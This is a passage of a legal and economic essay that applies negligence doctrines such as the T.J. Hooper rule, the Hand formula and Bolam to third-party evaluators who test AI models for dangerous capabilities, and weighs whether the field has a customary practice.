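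The criticism of Hand's account of the facts is partly fair. Coxe heard the witnesses and believed the 90% figure, which Hand's opinion does not mention. But in Coxe's account the figure came from one captain, and many of the radios belonged to the masters. The judges could both be right, Coxe about what tugs carried and Hand about what their owners provided. A court would face the same choice if staff at most evaluators tried a technique on their own initiative but few evaluators required it.

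If Epstein is right, the owner would have lost under a pure custom test too, and the tugs are a poor example of a trade that lagged. That weakens the case as an illustration more than it weakens the rule, which courts have since applied to many other trades. A federal court in Wisconsin cited the case as recently as 2023. Hemel, following Landes and Posner, notes that later courts have generally not rejected the custom defence as flatly as Hand seemed to. They treat custom as evidence, which is consistent with Hand's remark that a trade's usages may be persuasive.

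### People who bargain and people who do not

Landes and Posner had a more basic objection. The coal owners were the tugs' customers, and if a radio saved customers far more than it cost, a tug owner could have installed one and charged more for the safer service. In that case, they argued, it is "impossible to understand" why radios would not already be customary.

Posner, who was also a federal judge, applied the idea in a case about a runaway barge. In April 1988 a tug crew tied up a barge of lumber at a dock on a canal near Chicago. The dock's operator took almost five days to arrange for somebody to unload it, and nobody inspected the ropes in that time. The ropes broke, and the barge drifted into another dock and two boats, causing just over $100,000 in damage. The barge's owner and the dock's operator each blamed the other.

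In *Rodi Yachts Incorporated v. National Marine Incorporated*, Posner (1993) distinguished harm to strangers from harm to customers. The owners of the damaged boats were strangers to both firms in the dispute. An industry has no commercial reason to count the cost of injuring strangers unless courts make it pay, so its customary precautions may be too weak, and Hand's rule is "obviously sound". Customers can leave or insist on a lower price, so custom between firms that deal with each other is likely to reflect what both sides want. Posner therefore told the trial judge to settle the dispute between the two firms by asking which had departed from custom, without a full cost-benefit analysis of barge transport.

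Evaluators have both kinds of relationship. The developer can bargain for longer testing, more attempts or a different method. If the developer later sues the evaluator over a missed capability, Posner's reasoning favours holding the evaluator to the customary amount of testing, or whatever the two agreed. Some evaluators, such as METR, accept no payment, but this makes little difference. Posner treated the barge owner and the dock operator as contracting parties because their contracts with customers tied them together, even though they had no written contract with each other and exchanged no money.

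If a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital's network, the hospital is in the position of the boat owners. It never had a chance to ask for more testing. The developer might prefer a short test with a reassuring result, and the evaluator might be glad to provide one, since neither would bear most of the harm from a mistake. Custom that develops from such bargains deserves little weight against the hospital.

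Posner's own reasoning suggests an exception, because he thought firms would take good precautions towards strangers if they expected to pay for the harm. A developer that feared large claims would push its evaluators to test thoroughly, and their custom would then reflect some of the risk to the public. At present that pressure is probably weak, because victims will often be unable to trace the harm to a model.

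The dock's operator also argued that it employed nobody who knew how to inspect a barge's ropes. Posner answered that a firm "gets no points for the limitations of its competence", and that it could have told the barge's owner it would not be inspecting, perhaps with a 20-cent phone call. An evaluator who lacks the staff or the access for a customary test should likewise tell the developer. That would help her defend against a claim by the developer, but it would not warn the hospital unless a public report also disclosed the limitation.

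### What happened to accountants

Accounting is the closest existing profession to AI capability evaluation. A company pays a firm to examine its accounts, and investors who have never dealt with the firm rely on its opinion. Sommer (1973), a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, singled out two cases that had shocked accountants.

The first was the Southern District of New York's *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp* (1968). BarChris built bowling alleys and sold bonds to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors could sue the accountants over false figures in the prospectus, and the accountants had to show that they had investigated reasonably. The auditors, Peat Marwick, had not noticed that one recorded sale never took place. *Securities Regulation Keyed to Coffee*, a student brief from StudyBuddy Pro, reports that the firm had met neither its own internal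 standards nor the recognised standards of auditing.

The judge in the BarChris case held that the law should not demand more of accountants than their profession's standards, and that Peat Marwick had fallen short of them. The firm's reviewer had asked BarChris's officers questions and accepted their answers without checking them. METR also relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it told its readers that it had. An evaluator that did not disclose such an assumption would look more like Peat Marwick.

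The second case was a criminal prosecution. Harold Roth controlled two companies, Continental Vending and Valley Commercial. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Simon*, Continental lent Valley $3.5 million, Valley passed the money to Roth, and Continental's auditors found that he could not repay it. They certified the accounts anyway, with a note that did not disclose where the money had gone. A jury convicted three of the auditors, including a senior partner and a senior associate, of certifying a false or misleading statement.

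In *United States of America v. Carl J. Simon* (1969), leading accountants testified for the defence at trial that the note was consistent with accepted accounting principles. The Second Circuit upheld the convictions. It accepted that compliance with professional standards was evidence in the defendants' favour, and could be very persuasive, but held that it was not a complete defence. Because the case was criminal, the jury had to decide whether the accountants had acted dishonestly, not whether they had been careful enough, so the decision is only indirect authority on negligence.

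The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because they addressed different questions. BarChris concerned how much checking an auditor must do, and the judge applied the profession's standard. In Simon, the auditors already knew the damaging fact, and the question was whether they could leave it out. On this view, an evaluator could rely on professional standards, if any existed, to justify the number of attempts she ran. They would help her much less if she had seen the model succeed and followed a customary report format that omitted the success.

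Other courts have given accountants more protection. In SEC v. Arthur Young (1979), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to impose duties on auditors beyond compliance with their profession's standards. Go Syfert, a case-law database, lists later decisions that cite the case. All these judges could consult written auditing standards, but a judge in an evaluator's case would have no equivalent.

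### Why the rule suits a young field

In a new field, people often settle on a practice before anyone has checked whether it works. The first evaluators to test for some danger will choose a number of attempts that fits the time they have, and later ones may copy them. If custom were a complete defence, a court would have to accept that number even after someone showed it was far too low. An evaluator who adopted a better method early would also gain no legal advantage from it, and might weaken her legal position if she later went back to the old one.

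Landes and Posner would reply that useful precautions spread without help from judges. Hemel's answer is that somebody must first find out which precautions are useful, and that no single firm may have a reason to pay for this. He gives a simplified example:

- A radio costs 7. Without it a tug owner expects to lose 10 in accidents. With it he expects to lose either 1 or 9, and he thinks the two equally likely.
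- If he does nothing, his expected cost is 10. If he buys the radio without knowing how well it works, his expected cost is 7 plus 5, or 12.
- A study that would settle the question costs 2. If he pays for it and buys the radio only if it works well, his expected cost is 11.

The owner sensibly does nothing. But if a hundred owners are in the same position, the study would cost 2 and save each of them 1 on average, or 100 in total. Nobody pays for it, since each hopes to use somebody else's results for free. A lawsuit over a lost cargo worth 1,000 changes this, because a claimant with an even chance of a favourable answer will spend 2 to get it.

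Evaluators face the same kind of question about whether a month of extra training brings out abilities that prompting misses. The answer would be useful to every evaluator but expensive for the one who produced it. Hemel allows that custom may be more trustworthy where the state does the research, or where a few large firms dominate, since those firms have more reason to pay for it themselves. Both conditions partly hold in AI, because it has a handful of large developers and government testing institutes. He also concedes that most negligence cases settle, and that judges decide others on causation without considering the precaution, so evaluators might learn very little from lawsuits.

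Under this rule, evaluators also could not avoid liability just by vouching for one another, because a judge or jury could find that they all did too little without finding a flaw in their reasoning.

### What everyone knew about the radio

That freedom helps a claimant less if they cannot show what the missing precaution would have achieved. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the evidence on this was clear. The forecasts were on record, and both masters testified about what they would have done if they had heard them. Four tugs on the same route had taken shelter. Hand remarked that courts seldom have such evidence from impartial experts, who had formed their opinions in the same circumstances and acted on them.

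Nobody has a record of what an unused test would have found. Ben's month of training might have brought out the hacking ability or produced twenty more failures. The hospital would have to show that his method was better without knowing its result, and a rerun years later would give only an imperfect answer.

Hand's inference that the tugs with radios were right is also harder to make about evaluators. Hand could infer this because the benefit of a radio was obvious, and Hemel admits that this makes the case a strained example for his own argument. If three in ten evaluators train models before testing them, that shows only that those three think the step is worthwhile. They could be wasting a month each time, and they cannot know unless they record what the training uncovers.

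Such a record would be the hospital's best evidence. It might show how often, on other models, training had revealed an ability that prompting had missed. That would establish only a likelihood, but Hand did not ask for certainty. He acknowledged that the evening forecast "scarcely foretold" a gale of forty to fifty miles an hour, but still thought it enough to send a prudent master into harbour. Without any figures, a judge who sets aside the evaluators' custom has little more than an impression of which evaluators were too slack.

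## Weighing the cost of more testing against the harm avoided: the Hand formula

Fifteen years after *The T.J. Hooper*, Learned Hand decided another case about boats and suggested how a judge could determine what care requires when custom does not settle the question.

### A barge with nobody aboard

On 4 January 1944 the barge Anna C lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Her owner, the Conners Marine Company, had hired her out with a bargee to look after her. Five other barges were tied up on her outer side. A tug called the Carroll came to fetch a barge from the next pier, but a line between the two groups of barges was in its way. A deckhand and a harbourmaster employed by the company that had chartered the tug adjusted the Anna C's ropes to their satisfaction and threw off the line. Soon afterwards the ropes gave way and all six barges drifted downriver. The Anna C hit a tanker,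 whose propeller made a hole near her bottom, and she sank.

Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence.

In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand considered the barge's collision damage separately from its sinking. He did not blame the bargee's absence for the breakaway, because the two men handling the ropes would have ignored any protest from him. Conners could therefore recover the cost of the collision in full. But a bargee on board would have found the leak and called for help, so Conners would have to bear part of the loss from the sinking if the bargee's absence was careless.

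Hand reviewed a century of decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule. He thought there could not be one, because the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the seriousness of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). He put this into algebra, with the owner liable if B < PL.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He said the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, but also that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Because barges were constantly moving in and out during the short days of a wartime January, he held that Conners should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours. Conners had to bear a third of the sinking loss. Hand left open whether a bargee must also stay at night, and said that any harbour custom on this should perhaps control.

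### One more precaution at a time

Hand's formula compares the burden of a precaution with the whole expected loss. This is accurate only if the precaution would prevent the whole loss, but most precautions just make the loss less likely. Economists therefore use a marginal version, which compares the cost of one more precaution with the harm it would prevent.

The figures below come from an example in Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), in which an accident would cause a loss of 100.

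| Level of care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 |

Moderate care costs 3 more than no care and reduces the expected loss by 5. High care costs another 3 but reduces the loss by only 2 more, so moderate care is best. A judge who applied Hand's words literally to somebody who had taken moderate care would compare the extra 3 with the remaining expected loss of 10 and find her negligent, although the extra care would have cost more than it saved.

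In an AI case, the fair comparison is between the price of one more test and the harm that test would have averted, given the tests already done. A judge could easily make the same mistake and compare the price with all the harm that a dangerous model might do, which would make nearly every omitted test look negligent.

Shavell assumes that the law should minimise the combined cost of precautions and accidents. He shows that if courts require the level of care that does this, people will choose it, because it costs them less than paying for accidents. But to set that level, a court must know what each level of care costs and how much it reduces the risk. An evaluator's invoices will show fairly well what a test costs, but how much risk it would have removed is harder to determine.

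### Naming the missing test

Mark Grady, an American law professor, pointed out that a claimant names a particular precaution that the defendant did not take, and the court considers whether that precaution was worth taking. The claimant does not normally ask the court to work out the ideal level of care. *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions* (Guttel, 2007) cites Grady and quotes the legal scholar Bruce Chapman, who says the claimant must show that the precaution would have prevented the injury and that it was reasonable to require it, for example because it would pass Hand's test.

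A hospital would therefore have to name the specific precaution Ana should have taken when testing the model's hacking ability, such as training the model on similar tasks for a month, giving it a web browser, or making two hundred attempts instead of twenty. These precautions have different costs and different chances of finding anything. Extra attempts cost little, but they are useless if the model needs further training before it can succeed. A month of training is more likely to bring out the ability, which helps the hospital prove that the omission mattered, but its cost makes the omission easier to excuse.

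The hospital also picks the precaution it says Ana should have taken after the attack has happened. If investigators have recovered the criminal's prompts, the hospital's lawyers can name the one test that would have found the ability, and that test may look very cheap. Ana had to choose among perhaps hundreds of tests without knowing which would succeed. A judge could correct for this by counting the cost of all the tests that looked equally promising at the time, unless something should have led Ana to the one that would have worked.

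### The formula for a test

A bargee can call for help when he sees water coming in. A test only produces information, which prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. The probability in Hand's formula therefore has to be broken into steps. The version below extends the marginal formula to evaluations, and there is no sign that a court has used it. Leaving out a test is negligent if

B < q × d × r × h × L

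where B is the burden of the test and

- q is the chance that the model has a dangerous capability that the tests so far have missed;
- d is the chance that the extra test would find the capability if it is there;
- r is the chance that finding it would change the release decision;
- h is the chance that the capability would otherwise lead to harm;
- L is the size of that harm.

Multiplying q by d gives the test's yield, the probability that it would find something the earlier tests did not. If the developer would respond by adding safeguards instead of withholding the model, some risk would remain, so h should be only the part of the risk that the safeguards remove.

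The burden of more testing includes the evaluator's bill and the losses from a delayed release, both to the developer and to people who would have benefited from the model. It also includes false alarms, in which a test seems to reveal an ability that the model lacks or could not use in practice. The developer may then spend months on safeguards it does not need.

Every figure in this example is invented. An extra test costs $80,000 in staff time and computing, and the delay costs another $60,000. A 3% chance of a false alarm that would cost $2 million adds $60,000, so B is $200,000. Suppose q is 2%, d is 30%, r is 50%, h is 1% and L is $10 billion. The yield is 0.6%, so the chance that the test would avert the harm is 0.6% × 50% × 1%, or 3 in 100,000. Multiplying by L gives a benefit of $300,000, which is more than B, so leaving out the test is negligent. If q is only 1%, the benefit is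 $150,000, and leaving it out is not negligent.

An evaluator can use the same figures to work out when she may stop testing. Suppose she starts with q at 2%, runs the test and finds nothing, so q falls to about 1.4%. A second test with the same cost and the same chance of success is now worth about $211,000, so she should run it. If that also finds nothing, q falls to about 1%. A third test is then worth about $149,000, which is less than it costs, so she can stop. This assumes that each test has a 30% chance of finding the capability if it is there, even after earlier tests have missed it. Repeating the same method would usually have a lower chance.

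### What to ask when nobody knows q

Neither side in a lawsuit could measure q directly, and the evidence on whether anyone can estimate q and d raises difficulties of its own. A court can avoid part of the problem by working backwards. It takes the other figures as given and calculates the value of q at which the test would be just worth its cost:

break-even q = B ÷ (d × r × h × L)

In the example, the break-even q is $200,000 divided by $15 million, or about 1.33% (1 in 75). If L is $1 billion, it is about 13.3%.

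The court can then ask whether a careful evaluator, knowing what this one knew, would have thought there was at least a 1 in 75 chance of having missed the capability. This is easier than estimating q. If one expert says 3% and another says 10%, the judge need not choose between them, because both figures are above 1 in 75. If the experts say 0.5% and 5%, one figure is below 1 in 75 and the other is above it, so the judge must weigh the evidence. The claimant must prove breach on the balance of probabilities, so she loses unless she persuades the judge that the true figure was probably above 1 in 75.

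Evidence might show whether q was above or below the threshold even if it could not fix q precisely. A missed capability would be more likely if the model had nearly succeeded on several tasks, or if its scores had risen each time the evaluator improved her prompts. It would be less likely if the scores had stayed flat through several serious improvements.

A court can also work backwards to the other figures. If q is 2%, the test is worth running when d is at least 20%. If both q and d are unknown, the break-even yield is 0.4%, or one discovery in 250 tests. The yield may be the most practical figure for a witness, because an evaluator could have a record of how often the same kind of test found something on earlier models, even if she could not say how many capabilities it missed.

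The break-even figure is only as reliable as its inputs. In the example, a tenfold change in L moves the figure from 1.33% to 13.3%, so two experts who agree about q may still disagree about the verdict. The calculation would at least show that their disagreement was about the size of the harm.

### A glaucoma test for patients under 40

The best-known decision to require a test that a profession did not use came from Washington State. Barbara Helling first saw two ophthalmologists in 1959 for short-sightedness. From 1963 she went back repeatedly with problems that they blamed on her contact lenses. In October 1968 one of them measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure damages the optic nerve. She was 32 and had lost essentially all her peripheral vision. He thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or more.

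In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40. One of the doctors testified that at most about one in 25,000 people under 40 had glaucoma, compared with 2 to 3% of those over 40. The jury found for the doctors. The Supreme Court of Washington reversed and held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, leaving a new jury to decide only the damages. The court quoted Hand's passage from *The T.J. Hooper* about professions that lag behind, and emphasised that the test was simple, harmless and relatively cheap, while the damage from late detection was grave.

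These are the considerations in Hand's formula, but the judges did not mention the formula or do any arithmetic. Suppose the test cost $10 and always worked. Testing 25,000 patients would cost $250,000 and find one case. Most people would probably pay that to save somebody's sight, but the sum is large enough that whether testing is worthwhile depends on the other costs.

The majority did not count false alarms. Justice Utter, who agreed with the result, acknowledged that a high reading only leads to further tests, which confirm or rule out the disease. *New Perspectives on Glaucoma Screening* (1981) estimated that only about one in ten people with raised pressure has glaucoma. At that rate, nine healthy people would need further tests for every real case, and probably more among the young, because the disease is rarer. The article also put the disease's prevalence among people over 40 below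 1%, well under the doctor's figure.

Utter also found it illogical to call doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He thought the court was imposing something close to strict liability, under which a person pays for harm she causes even if she was not at fault. He accepted this because he thought an innocent patient should not have to bear the loss.

The legislature responded with a statute, RCW 4.24.290. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the same court held that the rule in *Helling* survived, so reasonable prudence could still require more than the profession's usual care. The patient was 54, and her severe short-sightedness doubled her risk of glaucoma.

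Helling is a weak precedent for requiring more AI tests, because the doctors knew the yield of the test they left out. Ophthalmologists knew from examining many patients roughly how common the disease was at each age, and they knew the test could detect its signs. A patient with a positive result would nearly always accept treatment, and without it she would probably lose much of her sight. In the formula, d, r and h were all fairly high, and q was the one in 25,000 figure. An evaluator has no such record for a new model and cannot assume that the developer will act on what she finds.

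### Who has a reason to find out

A rule about testing also affects how much people want to find out about risk. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) examines this effect. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) restates the results and extends them to people who can buy insurance. In these models, someone about to do something that may be dangerous can find out whether it is before deciding how careful to be. This describes a developer about to release an AI model better than it describes an outside evaluator, who does not make the release decision.

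Information is valuable in these models because it lets people match their care to the danger. Someone who does not know how dangerous an activity is must choose a middling level of care, which is wasteful if the activity is safe and inadequate if it is dangerous. Under strict liability she pays for all the harm she causes, so she gets the full benefit of finding out and has the right incentive to do so.

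Shavell found that the effect of negligence law depends on the details of the rule. Under what he called complete negligence, the required care includes finding out about the risk, and a person who did not is liable however careful she was otherwise. Other versions require the care that would be best for someone who had found out. If a court considered only what the defendant actually knew, a developer could be better off not testing at all.

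Under the Hand formula, a developer can be negligent for not running a test, but only if the test was worth its cost. This avoids rewarding ignorance without requiring every possible test, though it may still give people too much reason to investigate. Shavell and Louis Kaplow argued that a person who learns what care is due and takes it escapes all liability, even for accidents that happen anyway, so the information is worth more to her than to society.

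Insurance can have the opposite effect. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that an insured person who does not find out how risky her activity is pays a premium based on the average risk, but if she finds out, she may learn that her risk and premium are high. A developer with liability cover might therefore prefer not to commission a thorough evaluation. They also show that, under strict liability, an insurer can restore the incentive to find out by giving a rebate to people who learn that their activity is dangerous and take the extra care it requires.

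### The case for doing the arithmetic

The formula's main advantage over the other tests is that a judge has to count harm to strangers as part of L, whatever the developer and evaluator agreed. Custom may not reflect that harm, as Posner pointed out, and under Bolam a hospital's losses count only to the extent that the evaluator's experts took them into account.

The required amount of testing also changes with the danger and the cost, even if industry custom has not changed. An evaluator should spend more on testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon than on testing whether it can help with a minor fraud. If better software cuts the cost of the extra test in the example from $200,000 to $50,000, the break-even q falls from 1.33% to 0.33%, and many evaluators who could have omitted the test would now have to run it.

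The formula could also benefit evaluators, because it gives them a reason to stop testing that does not depend on finding colleagues who would have stopped at the same point. An evaluator could write down her estimates before she signs her report, and a judge could later compare them with what people knew at the time. This would protect her against hindsight better than figures her lawyers came up with after the harm.

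Some scholars think judges already reason this way. Hylton (2024) argues that economic theory has succeeded in explaining the common law of torts, the judge-made law that includes negligence. On that view, the formula makes explicit how courts reason when they call a precaution inexpensive and an injury grave, as the judges did in Helling. Whether jurors reason this way is a separate question.

### When the possible loss is enormous

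The formula gives strange results when L is very large. If L in the example is $1 trillion instead of $10 billion, the break-even q falls to about 1 in 7,500, and nobody could say confidently whether q was above or below that. An evaluator who started with q at 2% and kept finding nothing would have to run fifteen tests, costing $3 million, before she could stop, compared with two tests at $10 billion. Larger losses would require still more tests.

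The usual reply is that h should fall as L rises. A capability that has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss may have only a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, in which case the two would add the same amount to the benefit. It is a mistake to combine the probability of an ordinary cyberattack with the cost of the worst imaginable catastrophe. A judge can avoid this by making the claimant give a separate probability for each kind of harm. But experts know least about the rarest disasters, and when L is a trillion dollars, a small error in h changes the result a great deal.

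Meanwhile the threat of paying such a sum may have little effect on the evaluator. Shavell notes that people may not bother to take due care if they lack the money to pay a judgment. An evaluator with $50 million in assets cannot lose more than that, however large the harm. With the original figures, the test has a 3 in 100,000 chance of averting the harm, so skipping it adds only about $1,500 to her expected liability, while running it costs $200,000. The formula would require her to run the test, but fear of liability would not be enough to make her do it.

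### Choosing the numbers

Lawyers can also choose inputs that produce the verdict they want. With L at $10 billion, a claimant's expert might put q at 4%, d at 50%, r at 80% and h at 2%, which makes the test worth $3.2 million. The defendant's expert might put them at 0.5%, 10%, 20% and 0.1%, which makes it worth $1,000. None of these figures is absurd, and no one could tell from any record which expert was right. The experts differ by a factor of 20 or less on each input, but multiplying the inputs makes their valuations differ by a factor of 3,200.

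The break-even method makes this easier to see, since each expert has to say what she must believe for her side to win. She can still choose convenient values for everything except q. Hand avoided the difficulty in Carroll Towing because the facts were clear enough that he needed no numbers. Hiring a bargee was ordinary, barges were moving about all day, and the bargee had no excuse for his absence. A judge might likewise treat the formula as a list of things to consider when assessing an evaluation, and find negligence only where the evaluator had omitted a cheap and promising test. The evaluator would then get less guidance in the cases where she needs it most.

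Uncertainty about the verdict can also lead to wasteful testing. In another of Shavell's examples, moderate care is again the best choice, but courts often misjudge how much care a person took. Someone who takes moderate care expects to pay 6.3 in total, including expected liability if a court wrongly finds her negligent. High care lowers that total to 5.45, so people take too much care. Shavell mentions a doctor who listens carefully to a patient's heart but also orders an unnecessary electrocardiogram, because a court can verify that the test was done.

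Shavell expects courts to ignore aspects of care that they cannot easily observe, such as how often a driver checks his mirror, and points out that negligence law then gives people no reason to attend to them. An evaluator might similarly run thousands of extra automated attempts because they are recorded in a log, rather than spend an afternoon working out why the model failed, which might reveal more but would leave little record.

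### Tests the evaluator cannot run and findings the developer ignores

A third-party evaluator may not control several of the formula's variables. If a developer refused to let Ana train its model, she could not have run that test, and a claimant would have to name another precaution. The obvious one is a warning in her report, which would have imposed almost no burden. Its benefit would depend on whether the developer or a regulator would have read the warning and arranged for the test, which would be difficult to prove.

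The value of r depends on the developer even when access is good. If a developer would probably release the model whatever the evaluator found, r might be 5% instead of 50%, and the break-even q in the example would rise from 1.33% to 13.3%. An evaluator would therefore have to do less testing for a developer that cares less about dangerous findings. Hand similarly did not blame the bargee for the barges breaking away, because the men on the ropes would have ignored any protest he made.

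A court could avoid this by asking how a careful developer would have responded to the finding. Bolitho is a partial analogy because the court also considered what Dr Horn ought to have done. But Dr Horn worked for the defendant, whereas an outside evaluator would be liable for the developer's indifference. The evaluator might also not know how much weight the developer would give her finding, especially if it had other tests to consider, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

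These difficulties are much smaller when the developer does its own testing. It can give its staff whatever access they need, knows what it would do with a bad result, and both bears the cost of delay and earns the revenue from release. A judge could fairly hold it to the value r would have in a careful company, because the developer made the release decision itself.

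## Whether AI evaluation has a customary practice that deserves weight

A judge can apply the Hand formula without evidence of custom, because it compares costs and risks directly. But Bolam and the T.J. Hooper rule depend on whether AI evaluation has practices that deserve a court's attention. An evaluator who relies on Bolam needs a testing method that responsible colleagues accept, and under T.J. Hooper either side can offer the field's usual practices as evidence.

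Ana, who ran twenty attempts per task and reported that the model could not hack, would use custom as a ceiling, arguing that she was entitled to stop where other evaluators stop. The hospital would use it as a floor, arguing that she left out a step every competent evaluator takes. A field can agree on the minimum steps long before it agrees on how much testing is enough, and AI evaluation seems to be in roughly that position in December 2026.

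### What the field has written down

The developers' version came first. In its 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum described three jobs that its member companies give to outsiders:

- An assessor may confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning.
- She may check whether the developer's conclusions are robust by using methods of her own, including attacks on the safeguards.
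- She may supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

A court would need to know which job the evaluator took on. The forum points out that someone who only reviews a test's design cannot catch errors that appear when the test runs, so it would be unfair to blame her for missing them.

An evaluator could not rely on the report as a professional code, because the forum describes the practices in it as current and emerging and says that prescribed standards do not exist yet. The forum also says that its members want different things from outside assessments and that assessors design them differently.

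The evaluators' own standard is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. It sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations and includes a checklist. One of its members, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to write the standard, has explained how it meets AEF-1 in practice:

- **Access.** It asks for the model as the public will get it and also for a version without safety filters, and it says publicly if its access was too limited.
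- **Conflicts of interest.** It takes no funding that depends on the results, and no developer may control its research.
- **Autonomy.** It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions.
- **Transparency.** It publishes which tests it ran, with which tools and settings, and what the results were.
- **Sensitive information.** It may withhold dangerous or confidential details, but a developer may not use redactions to hide poor results.

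These conditions concern independence, access and disclosure. By SecureBio's account, they do not specify how hard an evaluator must try, so she could comply with twenty attempts per task or two thousand, as long as she published the number. SecureBio lists its rules on test quality separately, as additions to AEF-1. For example, it keeps some tasks secret and compares a model's scores on them with its scores on the tasks it has shared. This mainly catches models that have seen the questions before, and such prior exposure causes false alarms more than missed capabilities.

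The rules that bear directly on missed capabilities are scattered. The UK AI Security Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires anyone who writes a test to show that a person or a leading model can complete at least one sample of it. The test writer must also run the test on a leading model and read the logs by hand, looking for broken tools and other faults that make a model seem weaker than it is. Such faults can change a result noticeably, as they did when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

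METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines recommend at least basic further training in following instructions, using tools and acting independently, together with the best available scaffold. They give Ben some support against Ana, but the month of training on hacking tasks that he wants is much more specific. METR also described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method. Its advice is that evaluators should ideally do as much elicitation as possible, which would not help a judge decide when an evaluator may stop.

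Governments have added little that a court could apply. In September 2025, America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still outlining a draft standard for testing AI. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, a developers' body, asked NIST for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI and cited the Forum's own reports as a record of the practices to include. If NIST did so, the developers' practices would gain official backing, and a court might give them more weight than they deserve.

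Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, have formed a network of testing institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which issued the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Its members are still discussing basic questions. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Canada's institute has written about how much evaluators should publish, and France's about what to prioritise when time, computing power and expertise are short. France's institute advises starting with which results bear on a decision. This resembles the variable r in the extended Hand formula, the chance that a finding would change the release decision.

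*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to grade current practice. It proposes four assurance levels, which show how much confidence an audit justifies, and describes level 1 as the peak of current practice. At level 2, which it recommends that the leading developers reach soon, auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

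Brundage and colleagues also found that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in older industries. The co-authors include staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all test models, so the criticism comes partly from within the field. The paper notes, however, that a listed author need not agree with every claim in it. A defence expert who called today's methods sufficient would have to explain why staff at several leading evaluators co-authored a paper that places those methods at the lowest of four levels.

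### The case that a custom exists

An English court could find a responsible body of opinion without a written code. About eleven surgeons were enough in De Freitas v O'Brien, and the AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations, each with several people who could give evidence.

Evaluators of different dangers also work in similar ways. METR tests whether models can escape human control, and SecureBio tests whether they can help with biological weapons. Both run tasks with a chosen set of tools, state what access they had, show the developer a draft and publish conclusions under their own names. Four competing developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated at the top of the report whether redactions had removed anything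 important to its conclusions. In September the AI Evaluator Forum named METR, SecureBio and Transluce as early adopters of AEF-1.

Agreement between developers and evaluators is more persuasive because their interests conflict on some of these points. Developers generally want to control what outside evaluators publish, while the evaluators want to publish freely. Yet the Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, lists independent judgment, technical rigour and a clear method among the marks of a good assessment, much as the evaluators do. Neither group represents the hospital, but on disclosure the evaluators' interests are closer to the public's than the developers' are.

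### The case that it does not

CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) described the field as "a handful of small third-party groups", mostly non-profits, with no settled arrangements for funding, access or reporting. The small number of evaluators would not by itself defeat a defence under Bolam. It is a bigger problem under the T.J. Hooper rule, because a practice shared by five organisations is much weaker evidence of what is practical or worthwhile than one shared by five hundred tug owners.

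Evaluators also do not control how long they test or what they see. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access to confidential information through individually negotiated contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. At Anthropic in 2026, METR had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5, but according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it worked on a review of the company's research for about eleven weeks, with interviews and internal data. The two projects had different purposes, so the difference is not in itself a fault, but they cannot establish a customary length of access.

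This is the most serious objection for a court that applies Bolam. McNair's direction protects a practice that professionals accept as proper, and evaluators may put up with short access without thinking it proper. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It concerns embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and assess its models and practices. More than 200 researchers and evaluators eventually signed, including the heads of several testing organisations. They asked for five things:

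- evaluators who are independent and keep full editorial control;
- several evaluation organisations at each company, with freedom to report their disagreements;
- openness about methods, findings and terms of access;
- protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

People usually petition for conditions they lack. If one of the signatories testified that ten days of API access was a responsible basis for reporting that a model lacked an ability, the hospital's lawyer would read her the last item on the list. She could reply that the letter was about evaluators inside companies and that a short outside test is still useful. That would be a fair answer if the evaluator had reported only what a short test can support.

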